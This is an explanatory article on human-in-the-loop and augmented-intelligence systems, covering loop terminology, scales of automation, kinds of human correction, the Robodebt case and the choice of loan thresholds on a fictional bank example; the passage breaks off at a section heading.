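# Human-in-the-loop AI: how much people control the rules, inputs and outcomes of automated decisions

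## What human-in-the-loop and augmented intelligence mean

Human-in-the-loop AI is automated decision-making in which a person keeps part of the control. Banks, hospitals and armies run such systems, and people's control over them ranges from approving every decision to choosing a few settings once a year. The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a cycle in which a machine measures something, acts on it and measures again. Engineers spoke of components "in the loop" by the 1940s, and "human in the loop" appeared in print in the 1950s.

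"Human-in-the-loop" refers both to the whole field and to one arrangement within it. In the strict sense, a system is human-in-the-loop when it cannot produce its decision without a person's contribution. For example, a supermarket self-checkout will not complete a sale of wine until an assistant has checked the customer's age. A system is human-on-the-loop when it decides by default and a person can stop or change the result, like adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front until the driver brakes. It is human-out-of-the-loop when no person can affect the decision while the system runs, like an airbag, which either deploys or does not within a fraction of a second of a crash.

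The checkout and the cruise control differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The wine stays unsold, but the car keeps driving. Telling on-the-loop from out-of-the-loop is harder, because it depends on whether the supervisor has a real chance to act. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that sorted robotic weapons into these three classes, counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter. The report held that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, and classed C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, as merely automatic. Yet the military analyst Peter W. Singer observed that C-RAM's operator has a veto but only half a second to use it. Israel's Iron Dome is formally in-the-loop, since an operator must give the command to fire, but that operator also has to decide almost at once.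 The labels therefore describe what happens by default, and are a poor guide to how much thought a person puts in. Engineers have made finer distinctions, with as many as ten levels of automation.

### Which loop?

In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" usually refers to people who help to build or improve a model. IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, a reference page from the international engineers' association, describes them as annotators or reviewers who take part in a model's training, evaluation or operation. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that the term often means interactive training, in which people give the AI input to improve its performance. The typical job is labelling, in which a person looks at an example and records the right answer. Sometimes the model selects the examples it is most uncertain about, a method called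 active learning. Labelling may end months before the model makes its first real decision.

Policymakers usually use "human in the loop" to mean somebody who reviews live decisions. Alan Dix's textbook glossary entry, *human-in-the-loop*, gives a similar definition, in which a human "makes or strongly influences the final decision". Dix adds that some people stretch the term to online chat systems that pass difficult queries to a human. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints an American Medical Association (AMA) policy that medical decisions should generally have a "qualified human in the loop" who can intervene or override the model's output. A person can also have the power to override an on-the-loop system, so the policy use blurs two arrangements that the strict definitions keep separate. Statutes add their own definitions.

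"Human-in-the-loop" has an older use in simulation, where the human is a trainee or a test subject and nobody's loan or diagnosis depends on the outcome. *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, from ACM SIGSIM, a computing society's simulation group, equates the term with simulation-based training, such as learning to fly in a flight simulator. It adds that designers also use these simulations to see how people perform with a proposed system.

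The terms matter most, and are least agreed on, in weapons policy. Human Rights Watch quoted a US Air Force forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than in it. The Pentagon's 2012 directive used different terms. In its review of the directive, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched "human-on-the-loop weapon" to "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and noted that the directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that sentence does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

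Several critics object to these terms. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) argues that "in the loop" began as an engineering requirement for a human who could halt the system, and that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away from it. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, says that people who use the phrase rarely specify which loop they mean, which could be anything from high-level strategy to a single operational step. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, urges the US Department of Defense to stop using the in-the-loop and on-the-loop categories to evaluate AI. DiNapoli argues that evaluations should focus on how and to what extent people retain control over a process, which can't be determined from a person's position relative to one decision. This seems right about the limits of the labels,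 but they are still worth keeping for the narrow purpose of describing what a system does if nobody intervenes.

### Augmented intelligence since 1960

A second vocabulary starts from the person and describes what the machine can add. Accounts of it usually begin with the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work in between. He had only thin evidence for this division of labour. In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding, converting and plotting data. When he compared six experiments on speech intelligibility, he spent hours calculating to put the figures into the same form and then saw the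 answer in a few seconds. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the older one, "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies all the direction and the machine extends the operator's strength or senses. In the other, "humanly extended machines", designers meant to automate the system fully, and operators handle whatever proved infeasible to automate. Much present human-in-the-loop work fits this second description better than it fits symbiosis. Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most tasks eventually, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines could do militarily significant thinking alone. That left perhaps 15 years to use the symbiosis, though he wrote that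 the figure "may be 10 or 500".

The word "augmented" comes from *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), in which Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In his example, an architect working at a screen sketches a building on a hillside and tries out walls and windows, while a computer "clerk" calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. After some hesitation, Engelbart also accepted the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term "intelligence amplification", on the understanding that the person's native intelligence stays the same. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained human together with tools, language and methods.

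The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the term "augmented intelligence" in 2018, in its first AI policy. The choice of word was deliberate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to 'augmented intelligence,' not 'artificial intelligence,' in new policy*. The AMA's current page, *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, describes the term as a way of thinking about AI that emphasizes its role in enhancing human intelligence rather than replacing it. IEEE's *Augmented Intelligence* is more explicit about authority, reserving the term for systems in which a human makes the final decision. It recommends that such tools offer ranked hypotheses with uncertainty estimates, so that the user has something to question.

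The meaning of augmented intelligence has changed. Engelbart's definition was about capability, so an experimenter could test it by checking whether people solve problems better with the tool than without it. The AMA and IEEE definitions are about roles, so a clinic can satisfy them with a tool that makes its physicians perform worse, as long as the physicians still decide. The term now means AI that supports a person's judgment while the person makes the decision. Whether the support helps has to be tested separately.

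Events are also testing the AMA's emphasis on assistance. In the association's 2026 survey, more than 80 per cent of physicians reported using AI professionally. Tyroch's resolution, submitted to an AMA section in March 2026, cites a Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic gained authority for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. The resolution asks the AMA to draft model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. That June, the association's delegates adopted further policies meant to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

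### AI-in-the-loop

When a physician decides and an AI advises, "human-in-the-loop" is an odd description of the physician's role. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) propose calling such a system "AI-in-the-loop", and they compare it with one they consider human-in-the-loop. The human-in-the-loop system recommends videos. People correct it when it shows something inappropriate, and it takes the corrections into account but still chooses what to show. The AI-in-the-loop system advises a physician, who could still treat patients without it. When the physician is about to prescribe oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, the system suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or change it because the patient had never mentioned the condition.

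They conclude from this that developers can reasonably judge the video system by the accuracy of its output. Accuracy is not enough for the clinical system, because a correct warning does not help the patient if the physician misreads or ignores it. Evaluators also need to measure health outcomes and compare results with and without each component. Both kinds of system inherit bias from their data, but an advisory system is also subject to bias in how people interpret its advice.

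*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* had already used "machine/algorithm-in-the-loop" for decisions in which the person makes the final call. The relabelling is a problem because Natarajan and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI is in charge, nearly the reverse of Dix's definition. By the strict definition given above, their clinical system is human-in-the-loop, because no prescription appears without the physician, but their video system is not, because it sends out recommendations whether or not anybody comments. "AI-in-the-loop" is therefore best read as a name for one kind of human-in-the-loop system, the advisory kind that the AMA and IEEE call augmented intelligence.

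Some systems also do not fit neatly into either category. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation because the AI flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them. But a person makes the final decision on every flagged transaction, while the AI decides the rest. Natarajan and colleagues partly account for such cases by treating the two categories as nested, so checking for drug interactions may suit automation even though the wider diagnosis does not. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) adds that the boundary moves over time. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools, may begin as an adviser and later make routine decisions itself, with people brought in only for exceptions.

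### Three points of control

An everyday case makes it easier to see where a person can stand. A bank receives 1,000 loan applications. Its system reads each applicant's income, debts and repayment record and produces a score, the estimated chance in per cent that the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone who scores 20 or more and lends to the rest. (The bank is fictional, and so are its figures.)

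People can steer these decisions at three points:

- **The decision rule.** Managers choose the threshold of 20, and may forbid the model to use certain facts, such as an applicant's postcode.
- **The input data.** Staff record which past loans went bad, and a clerk may correct an income that an applicant mistyped.
- **The outcome.** A loan officer may accept or reject the system's answer on a given application.

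The loop terms apply most naturally to the outcome. If every letter waits for an officer's signature, the officer is in the loop. If the letters go out at five o'clock unless the officer stops one, the officer is on the loop. If they go out the instant the score appears, nobody can intervene, yet the bank's managers may still argue over the threshold every month. A single label for the whole system hides the fact that people can have tight control at one point and none at another. Singer similarly observed that people take part in C-RAM mainly during the initial programming, and hardly at all once the gun is running.

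It also matters when people act. During training, the bank's developers fit the model to old loans whose outcomes are known; during operation, the finished model scores new applicants. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) makes the same distinction between training a model and using it to infer a result, and describes human oversight as possible at any stage from data collection to inference. The employee who marks last year's loans as repaid or defaulted is "in the loop" as machine-learning researchers use the phrase. But that employee doesn't review new applications, and an applicant who hears that the bank has a human in the loop will probably imagine the loan officer instead. An officer's mistake on one file affects only that applicant, while a systematic mistake in the labels can skew the score of every later applicant.

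The system can go wrong in two directions. Since it looks for likely defaulters, a "positive" is an applicant whom it marks as one. A false positive is then a person refused a loan who would have repaid it, and a false negative is a person who gets the loan and defaults. (A bank that looked for good customers would swap the two names.) Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants would default if they got a loan:

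| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused (score of 20 or more)** | 90 false positives | 60 correct refusals |
| **Approved (score below 20)** | 810 correct approvals | 40 false negatives |

The system makes 130 mistakes. Lending to everybody would produce only 100, all of them defaults, but which policy is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, and for whom. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 30, the bank might wrongly refuse 45 people instead of 90, but lend to 55 defaulters instead of 40. The bank learns about its false negatives when the payments stop, but it doesn't find out which of the people it turned away would have repaid. Neither the officer who reviews the files nor the developers who train the next model on them will see those mistakes unless somebody looks for them.

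## How the degree of human control is measured

The three loop terms classify systems by what happens when nobody intervenes, but each term covers a wide range of human control. A loan officer who chooses among three offers has more say than one who can only sign a refusal drafted by a computer, yet both are in the loop. Engineers were already grading such differences in the 1970s for machines that worked on the sea floor.

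### Ten levels and four stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) became known for a ten-level scale of automation. At the time, offshore work was taking divers to the limits of safe depth and no robot could do the work alone, so the practical course was to divide a task between an operator at the surface and a computer that could manage short stretches of it. The report reviewed vehicles that worked this way according to their "degree of automation". Later authors usually quote a reworded version of the scale from 2000, which the table below paraphrases and applies to the fictional bank.

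| Level | What the computer does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer reads the file and decides unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every loan the bank could offer, and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The refusal letter goes out once the officer signs |
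| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out and the officer gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the decision up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The officer hears about cases that the software picks out |
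| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The officer has no part in the decision and no right to hear of it |

The levels are in order, but they do not all measure the same thing. From level 1 to level 4, the officer does less and less of the choosing. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the computer needs the officer's approval or acts unless the officer objects. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts regardless, and the levels differ mainly in how much the officer is told. The numbers are only ranks, so there is no reason to think that moving from level 2 to 3 reduces the officer's control as much as moving from level 5 to 6.

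A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which part of the job the computer is doing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level of automation at each stage.

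Suppose the bank's software fetches each applicant's repayment record, while a clerk types in the income from a payslip. The software then calculates the score and recommends an answer, but an officer decides. Once the officer has signed, the software sends the letter and pays out any loan. The software does part of the acquiring of information, all of the analysis, none of the choosing beyond a recommendation, and nearly all of the carrying out. Another lender might do almost the reverse. Its officer interviews every applicant and types up the answers, and a model scores them. The software then decides by comparing the score with a threshold, with no human review, and a clerk telephones the applicant with the decision.

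The two lenders are hard to rank by degree of automation, which now refers both to how many stages the machine covers and to how far it acts alone in each. A system that matches another at three stages and exceeds it at the fourth has the higher degree. But the bank automates more of the information gathering and the carrying out of decisions, while its rival automates the decision itself, so the ranking depends on how much weight each stage is given. An applicant would probably give the decision the most weight.

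*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) uses "type" for the stage that is automated and "level" for the division of control. When automation unexpectedly makes work slower, worse or less safe, Taylor typically blames designers for fixing both type and level in advance. A system's degree of automation can change over time. For example, a bank could let its software do more of the work on a busy day than on a quiet one.

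Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model to help designers decide what to automate and how much. Their main criterion was how each type and level of automation would affect the people doing the work, but they also considered the automation's reliability and the consequences of its wrong decisions. They warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an officer who used to interview applicants now needs a different skill, recognizing when a score is misleading.

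### The gap between level 5 and level 6

More recently, Baum and Laux (2026) proposed a causal test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* to distinguish kinds of human control rather than degrees. Like the strict loop definitions, the test is based on whether the decision still happens if the person does nothing. They call a person in the loop a "gate" and a person on the loop a "switch".

The test shows a break between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. If the officer falls ill on the day the bank processes its 1,000 applications, no letters go out at level 5. At level 6, they all go out at five o'clock, including the 90 that refuse people who would have repaid. On the scale, this is one more step, like the step from 4 to 5, although nothing happens without the officer at either 4 or 5. Baum and Laux accept that the levels are useful for ranking how much authority a machine has, but they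 object that the ranking treats the move from approval (level 5) to veto (level 6) as just another increment.

At levels 1 to 5, the letter goes out only if the officer decides to send it, while at level 6 it goes out unless the officer stops it. From level 7 upwards, the officer learns of the letter only after it has gone out, if at all, and can only try to correct the outcome or change how the system treats later applicants.

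A compulsory signature is a gate even if the officer signs routinely, because the letter cannot go out without it. An officer who watches level 6 letters go out and stops none of them has had no causal effect on them. Baum and Laux still think such watching has value, because the officer would have stopped a bad letter.

Systems that decide some cases and hold others for a person are hard to classify. The fraud detection system described earlier fits neither definition as a whole, because people rule only on the transactions that the AI flags. But if the flagged transactions are treated as a separate process, the reviewer is a gate in that process. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. In their example, a driver is a gate for lane changes if the car waits for confirmation before making them, and also a switch for routing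 if the car reroutes itself around traffic unless the driver objects.

A person can act as a gate without thinking, so Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared and equipped to monitor a system and intervene in it. They argue that a good switch can protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They also see a conflict in having the same person act as a gate and oversee the system, because someone whose action the process needs is partly a component of it and may lack the distance to judge it. Their remedies include a separate reviewer higher up the organization, and software that shows the person where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

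A person's value as a check also depends on where their judgment comes from, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate dimension. A judge who reads a computer's estimate of reoffending can still weigh the case on other grounds and could have reached the same view without the estimate, an arrangement they call complementary intelligence. In hybrid intelligence, the person could not have formed the same judgment without the system, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display. Switches vary in the same way. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive-care clinician who can override an early-warning system but, after long use, has come to see danger as the system's model represents it. That clinician keeps the formal power of a switch but may still miss dangers that the model fails to detect.

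### Correction during, after and in advance

Baum and Laux also distinguish switches by when they work. In synchronous correction, a person watches the system run and can step in before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous correction, a person reviews logs daily or weekly and changes how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do, and nobody needs to watch it run.

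Correction is synchronous if it can still change the decision under review, however long it takes. If the bank holds its letters for a week and an officer reviews them before they are posted, the officer's control is slow but synchronous. Reviewing the same letters an hour after posting would be asynchronous. Only synchronous correction can protect an applicant from a mistake in their own case, while the other two kinds change the process.

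With automatic emergency braking, the driver can only exercise control in advance, because the car brakes too quickly to be corrected at the time. If the driver can adjust the sensitivity or the distance at which braking starts, perhaps within limits set by law, Baum and Laux count that driver as on the loop. Under the strict definitions, the same driver would be out of the loop. Baum and Laux add a condition so that not every design choice counts as human control. The person must be adjusting a live system for a particular use, and must be able to see how it behaves and revise the limits.

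That condition makes anticipatory correction similar to asynchronous correction. If the bank's managers review March's refusals and raise the threshold from 20 to 30 for April, they are correcting March's policy after the fact and setting April's in advance. Baum and Laux regard anticipatory control as different in kind because it governs which decisions are permissible instead of judging decisions already made. This distinction is clearest for a fixed prohibition, such as a ban on using postcodes, and much less clear for a threshold that managers revise every month.

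Interventions vary in size too. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) grades them roughly by the mental effort they demand. One example is a factory system that recommends replacing a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. The plant operator can simply reject the recommendation. With more effort, she can raise the level of fluctuation that counts as a fault in this case, then check old records to see whether the system would still have caught real failures at the new setting. Higher-grade interventions change the rule for certain types of future case, or affect several connected decisions at once.

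The grades of control are similar for continuous processes. A driver may pause a self-parking car while small children go past, or take over the steering to keep the wheels off the soil around a tree. Herrmann insists that an intervention should be temporary, with the automation resuming afterwards, and that people who constantly intervene should replace or reconfigure the system. By his standard, an emergency stop button is a poor form of control because it ends the process.

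### How much the person can tell the machine

A gate can be very narrow. Consider a route planner in a car. It may present one route, which the driver accepts or rejects. It may present several, and the driver picks one. Or the driver and the planner may work out the journey together, beginning with where and when to travel and ending with the type of route and the number of stops. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use this example to separate three classes of human involvement:

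- **Trivial monitoring:** the person can only stop the machine.
- **Endpoint action:** the person answers one question at the end, and the answer is the result.
- **Involved interaction:** the person answers several questions along the way, and the machine goes on computing between them.

The classes come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve. An "oracle machine" is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues use a person as the oracle, without assuming the person is right or even consistent. If *T* is the program and *f* stands for the person's answers, the combined system is *T^f*, and its class depends on how *T* uses *f*.

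Only "real queries" count, meaning questions where different answers lead to different sets of possible results. A program that collects an answer and then ignores it has made no real query, and stopping the program doesn't count as a result. With no real queries, the machine computes a total function, in which each input has one fixed output whatever the person thinks, and the person can only prevent that output. With one real query followed by an immediate halt, the machine reduces the whole problem to a single question, which mathematicians call a many-one reduction. With more than one real query, and possibly no limit fixed in advance, it is a Turing reduction, in which each answer can shape the next question.

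The mathematics doesn't account for how many options a person can handle in practice. A route planner could ask the driver a fixed series of questions, such as whether to prioritize speed or efficiency and how far apart fuel stations may be. In theory, it could instead calculate a route for every combination of answers and present them all at the end, which would turn involved interaction into endpoint action. But 20 yes-or-no questions have 2^20 combinations, just over a million, and a driver who can answer 20 questions can't choose sensibly from that many routes. Chiodo and colleagues make this point and conclude that designers must consider human limits as well as the formal class.

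Their ranking and the causal test can disagree, because the test checks whether the system needs the person, while the ranking's three classes measure how much the person can put into the result. If the car won't set off until the driver accepts its one route, the system needs the driver and is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense. Chiodo and colleagues would still put it in their lowest class, because the driver can't ask for a different route. The bank's level 5 officer is in the same position, able to block a refusal but not to offer a smaller loan. By contrast, an officer at level 3 chooses among three offers, which is endpoint action.

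Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where safety matters because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, which splits one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. They concede that long exchanges cause fatigue and confusion over roles, and that a person may answer many questions without changing the result much. It is also hard to establish which class a system belongs to, because an outsider who sees the questions cannot tell whether the program uses the answers. Proving that it does requires a close analysis of the computation.

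The classes also don't account for how much time a person has to act. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring because the operator could brake or steer but could not otherwise change the software's decisions. That label seems harsh for a person who could drive the car. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the operator, who had been looking down, with 0.2 seconds left. Even a driver with far more formal power could have done little with that warning.

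### Automation and control as two dimensions

The ten levels rest on the assumption that a person loses whatever control the machine gains. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) rejects this assumption, arguing that a single scale forces designers to choose a point between human control and automation when they could have a great deal of both. He admits that his own earlier work repeated this one-dimensional view, and he also finds it in the car industry's six levels of self-driving, numbered 0 to 5. Sheridan had doubts too, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

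Shneiderman's alternative puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four regions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that let surgeons make finer incisions |
| **Low human control** | Mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

The land mine is the clearest example of why automation and human control need to be measured separately. It has almost no automation by modern standards, yet nobody controls it once it is in the ground. On a single scale, it would wrongly rank as firmly under human control because it is so simple.

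Shneiderman does not want every system in the top right. Airbags have to act before a person could, and people who play the piano don't want a machine to do it for them. He also warns against too much automation, citing MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing left out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override. Too much human control is dangerous as well, so engineers build in limits. Pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground, and some cars will not start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol.

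Shneiderman's objection succeeds against a single number for a whole system but is weaker against the four stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, which he mentions but regards as still pointing towards full automation. A camera, one of the mature technologies he praises, can set the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. The four-stage model can already describe this combination of high automation in one function and high human control in another. Automation and human control still partly trade off within a single choice, since the photographer doesn't pick the exposure if the camera alone does. Shneiderman's two axes are better for showing designers what to aim for than for measuring what they have built, because he gives no units for either.

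### Six systems compared

When comparing real systems, it helps to look at human control over the rule, the inputs and the outcome separately. For example, VioGén, a Spanish system included in the table below, uses a police questionnaire to estimate the risk of further violence against women by partners or former partners. The software cannot produce a score until an officer has answered its questions, but the computed result stands by default. An accurate description of human control in VioGén would have to mention both facts.

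The table shows common arrangements, and the last column describes what happens to each result. For three of the systems, that depends on how the organization or user sets them up: whether a lender requires a signature, whether a screening programme has radiologists read every mammogram, and which permissions a programmer gives a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software).

| System | Who sets the rule | Who supplies the inputs | Gate, veto or neither |
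|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | The manufacturer; in some cars the driver adjusts the sensitivity | The car's sensors | Neither in practice, because it acts too fast |
| Spam filter | The email provider, partly by learning from what users mark as spam | Senders, through their messages | Neither at the time; the user can rescue a message later |
| Credit score | The scoring company builds the model; the lender picks the threshold | Lenders' records and the applicant | Gate if an officer must sign; neither if the threshold decides alone |
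| Police risk questionnaire | The authority that designs the questions and their weights | Police officers, often from a victim's account | Veto, in that the result stands unless an officer changes it |
| Mammogram triage | The developer trains the model; the screening programme picks the thresholds | Radiographers, who take the images | Gate where a radiologist reads every scan; neither for scans the system clears alone |
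| Coding agent | The developer trains the model; the user gives instructions and permissions | The user, plus files and web pages the agent opens | Gate if each command needs approval; veto if the user only watches; neither if it runs unattended |

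## How people set the decision rules

People chose the rules for all six systems, but some people specify every step of the calculation and others specify little more than the goal. The four main methods, from most to least direct, are writing the rule by hand, choosing a threshold on a learned score, choosing what a model learns to predict, and giving a language model written instructions. Many systems combine these methods. At the fictional bank, somebody decided that the score should predict default, and managers then chose the threshold of 20. A ban on using postcodes would be a rule written by hand.

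### Rules written by hand

People who write a rule by hand control all of it, and the machine only carries it out. Suppose a bank programs its software to refuse a loan to anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income. A manager can read that rule, work out how it will affect any applicant and change it by editing one line. However, the software will also repeat the author's mistakes in every case they affect.

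Australia's Robodebt scheme did this on a national scale. The Department of Human Services built it to recover overpaid benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the calculation. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight. The software took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the number of fortnights and compared the average with each fortnightly report. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so.

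The rule assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight. A student might earn A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then study and draw a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings while she studies. Her average over the 26 fortnights would be A$500, so the software would infer that she hid A$500 in each fortnight of study, or A$6,500 in total. The assumption was especially poor for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to an article in Austaxpolicy whose author also wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry.

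The software repeated this mistake for everybody with irregular earnings, and nobody in the department had to review a case before the software raised a debt. Recipients were best placed to stop the error. They had something like a veto, but they also had to find the evidence. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, they could have to prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight several years earlier.

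The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the method was flawed from the outset. The method often gave inaccurate results, did not comply with the Social Security Act and caused suffering to recipients and their dependants. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also identified the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

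Published totals vary, partly because they count different things. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme was meant to save money but eventually cost the government about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

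Although the rule was simple, some of the people who could have stopped it didn't know what it was. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 didn't mention the averaging or official advice that such averaging was unlawful. After an investigation in 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct, and referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke the law.

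Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make such a rule easier to challenge. The commission wanted the responsible departments to document the assumptions behind such measures and to consult frontline staff when designing new programmes. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms wherever government automates decisions, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit them. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a legal analysis of the reforms made or contemplated since, Carney argues that they protect individual rights better than before. Carney considers their potential to prevent systemic harm promising but untested, and thinks they do little about the deeper structural causes of such failures.

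### Thresholds on a learned score

When a bank's model learns from old loans how to score applicants and managers choose only the minimum score for a loan, people set just one part of the decision rule. The managers control how cautious the bank is, while the model determines which applicants reach that score.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that refusing a good borrower forgoes 1,000 in profit and that lending to a defaulter loses 10,000. If an applicant's probability of default is *p*, the expected costs of the two decisions are:

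- **Lending:** *p* × 10,000
- **Refusing:** (1 − *p*) × 1,000

The bank should refuse when lending has a higher expected cost than refusing, which is when *p* × 10,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000. Adding *p* × 1,000 to both sides gives *p* × 11,000 > 1,000, so the threshold for *p* is 1,000/11,000, or about 9.1 per cent. At that threshold, the profit from ten good borrowers equals the loss on one defaulter. In general, if *G* is the profit forgone on a good borrower and *L* is the loss on a defaulter, the threshold is *G* / (*G* + *L*).

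| Profit forgone on a good borrower | Loss on a defaulter | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.3% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. The formula also gives the ratio that a threshold implies. A bank that refuses applicants at a 20% risk of default is acting as though a defaulter costs it four times as much as a lost customer, even if nobody there has stated that ratio.

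The earlier figures for the bank's 1,000 applicants show what a poor threshold costs. At a threshold of 20, the bank wrongly refuses 90 people and lends to 40 defaulters. Each wrongful refusal costs it 1,000 and each defaulter 10,000, for a total of 490,000. If the bank raised the threshold to 30, it would lend to 45 more good borrowers but also to 15 more defaulters, and the total would rise to 595,000. But if each defaulter cost the bank only 2,000, perhaps because the loans were secured on property, the same change would cut the total from 170,000 to 155,000.

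This calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 9 in 100 of the applicants who score 9 default. If 18 in 100 of them default, a bank that refuses applicants above 9.1 will lend to people it should refuse under its own cost figures. The calculation also uses the same pair of costs for every applicant, although a bank loses more when a large loan defaults than when a small one does.

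The formula can't settle whose costs to count. The figure of 1,000 is the bank's lost profit, and leaves out what a refusal does to somebody who needed the money to keep a business open. If the managers valued that harm at another 1,000, the threshold would rise from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent. A statistician can estimate how many borrowers default, but how much weight to give the applicant's interests is a moral and commercial choice, and so the threshold is a sensible thing for managers to control. (A system can also have thresholds that determine which cases go to a person, the subject of a later section.)

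### What the model learns to predict

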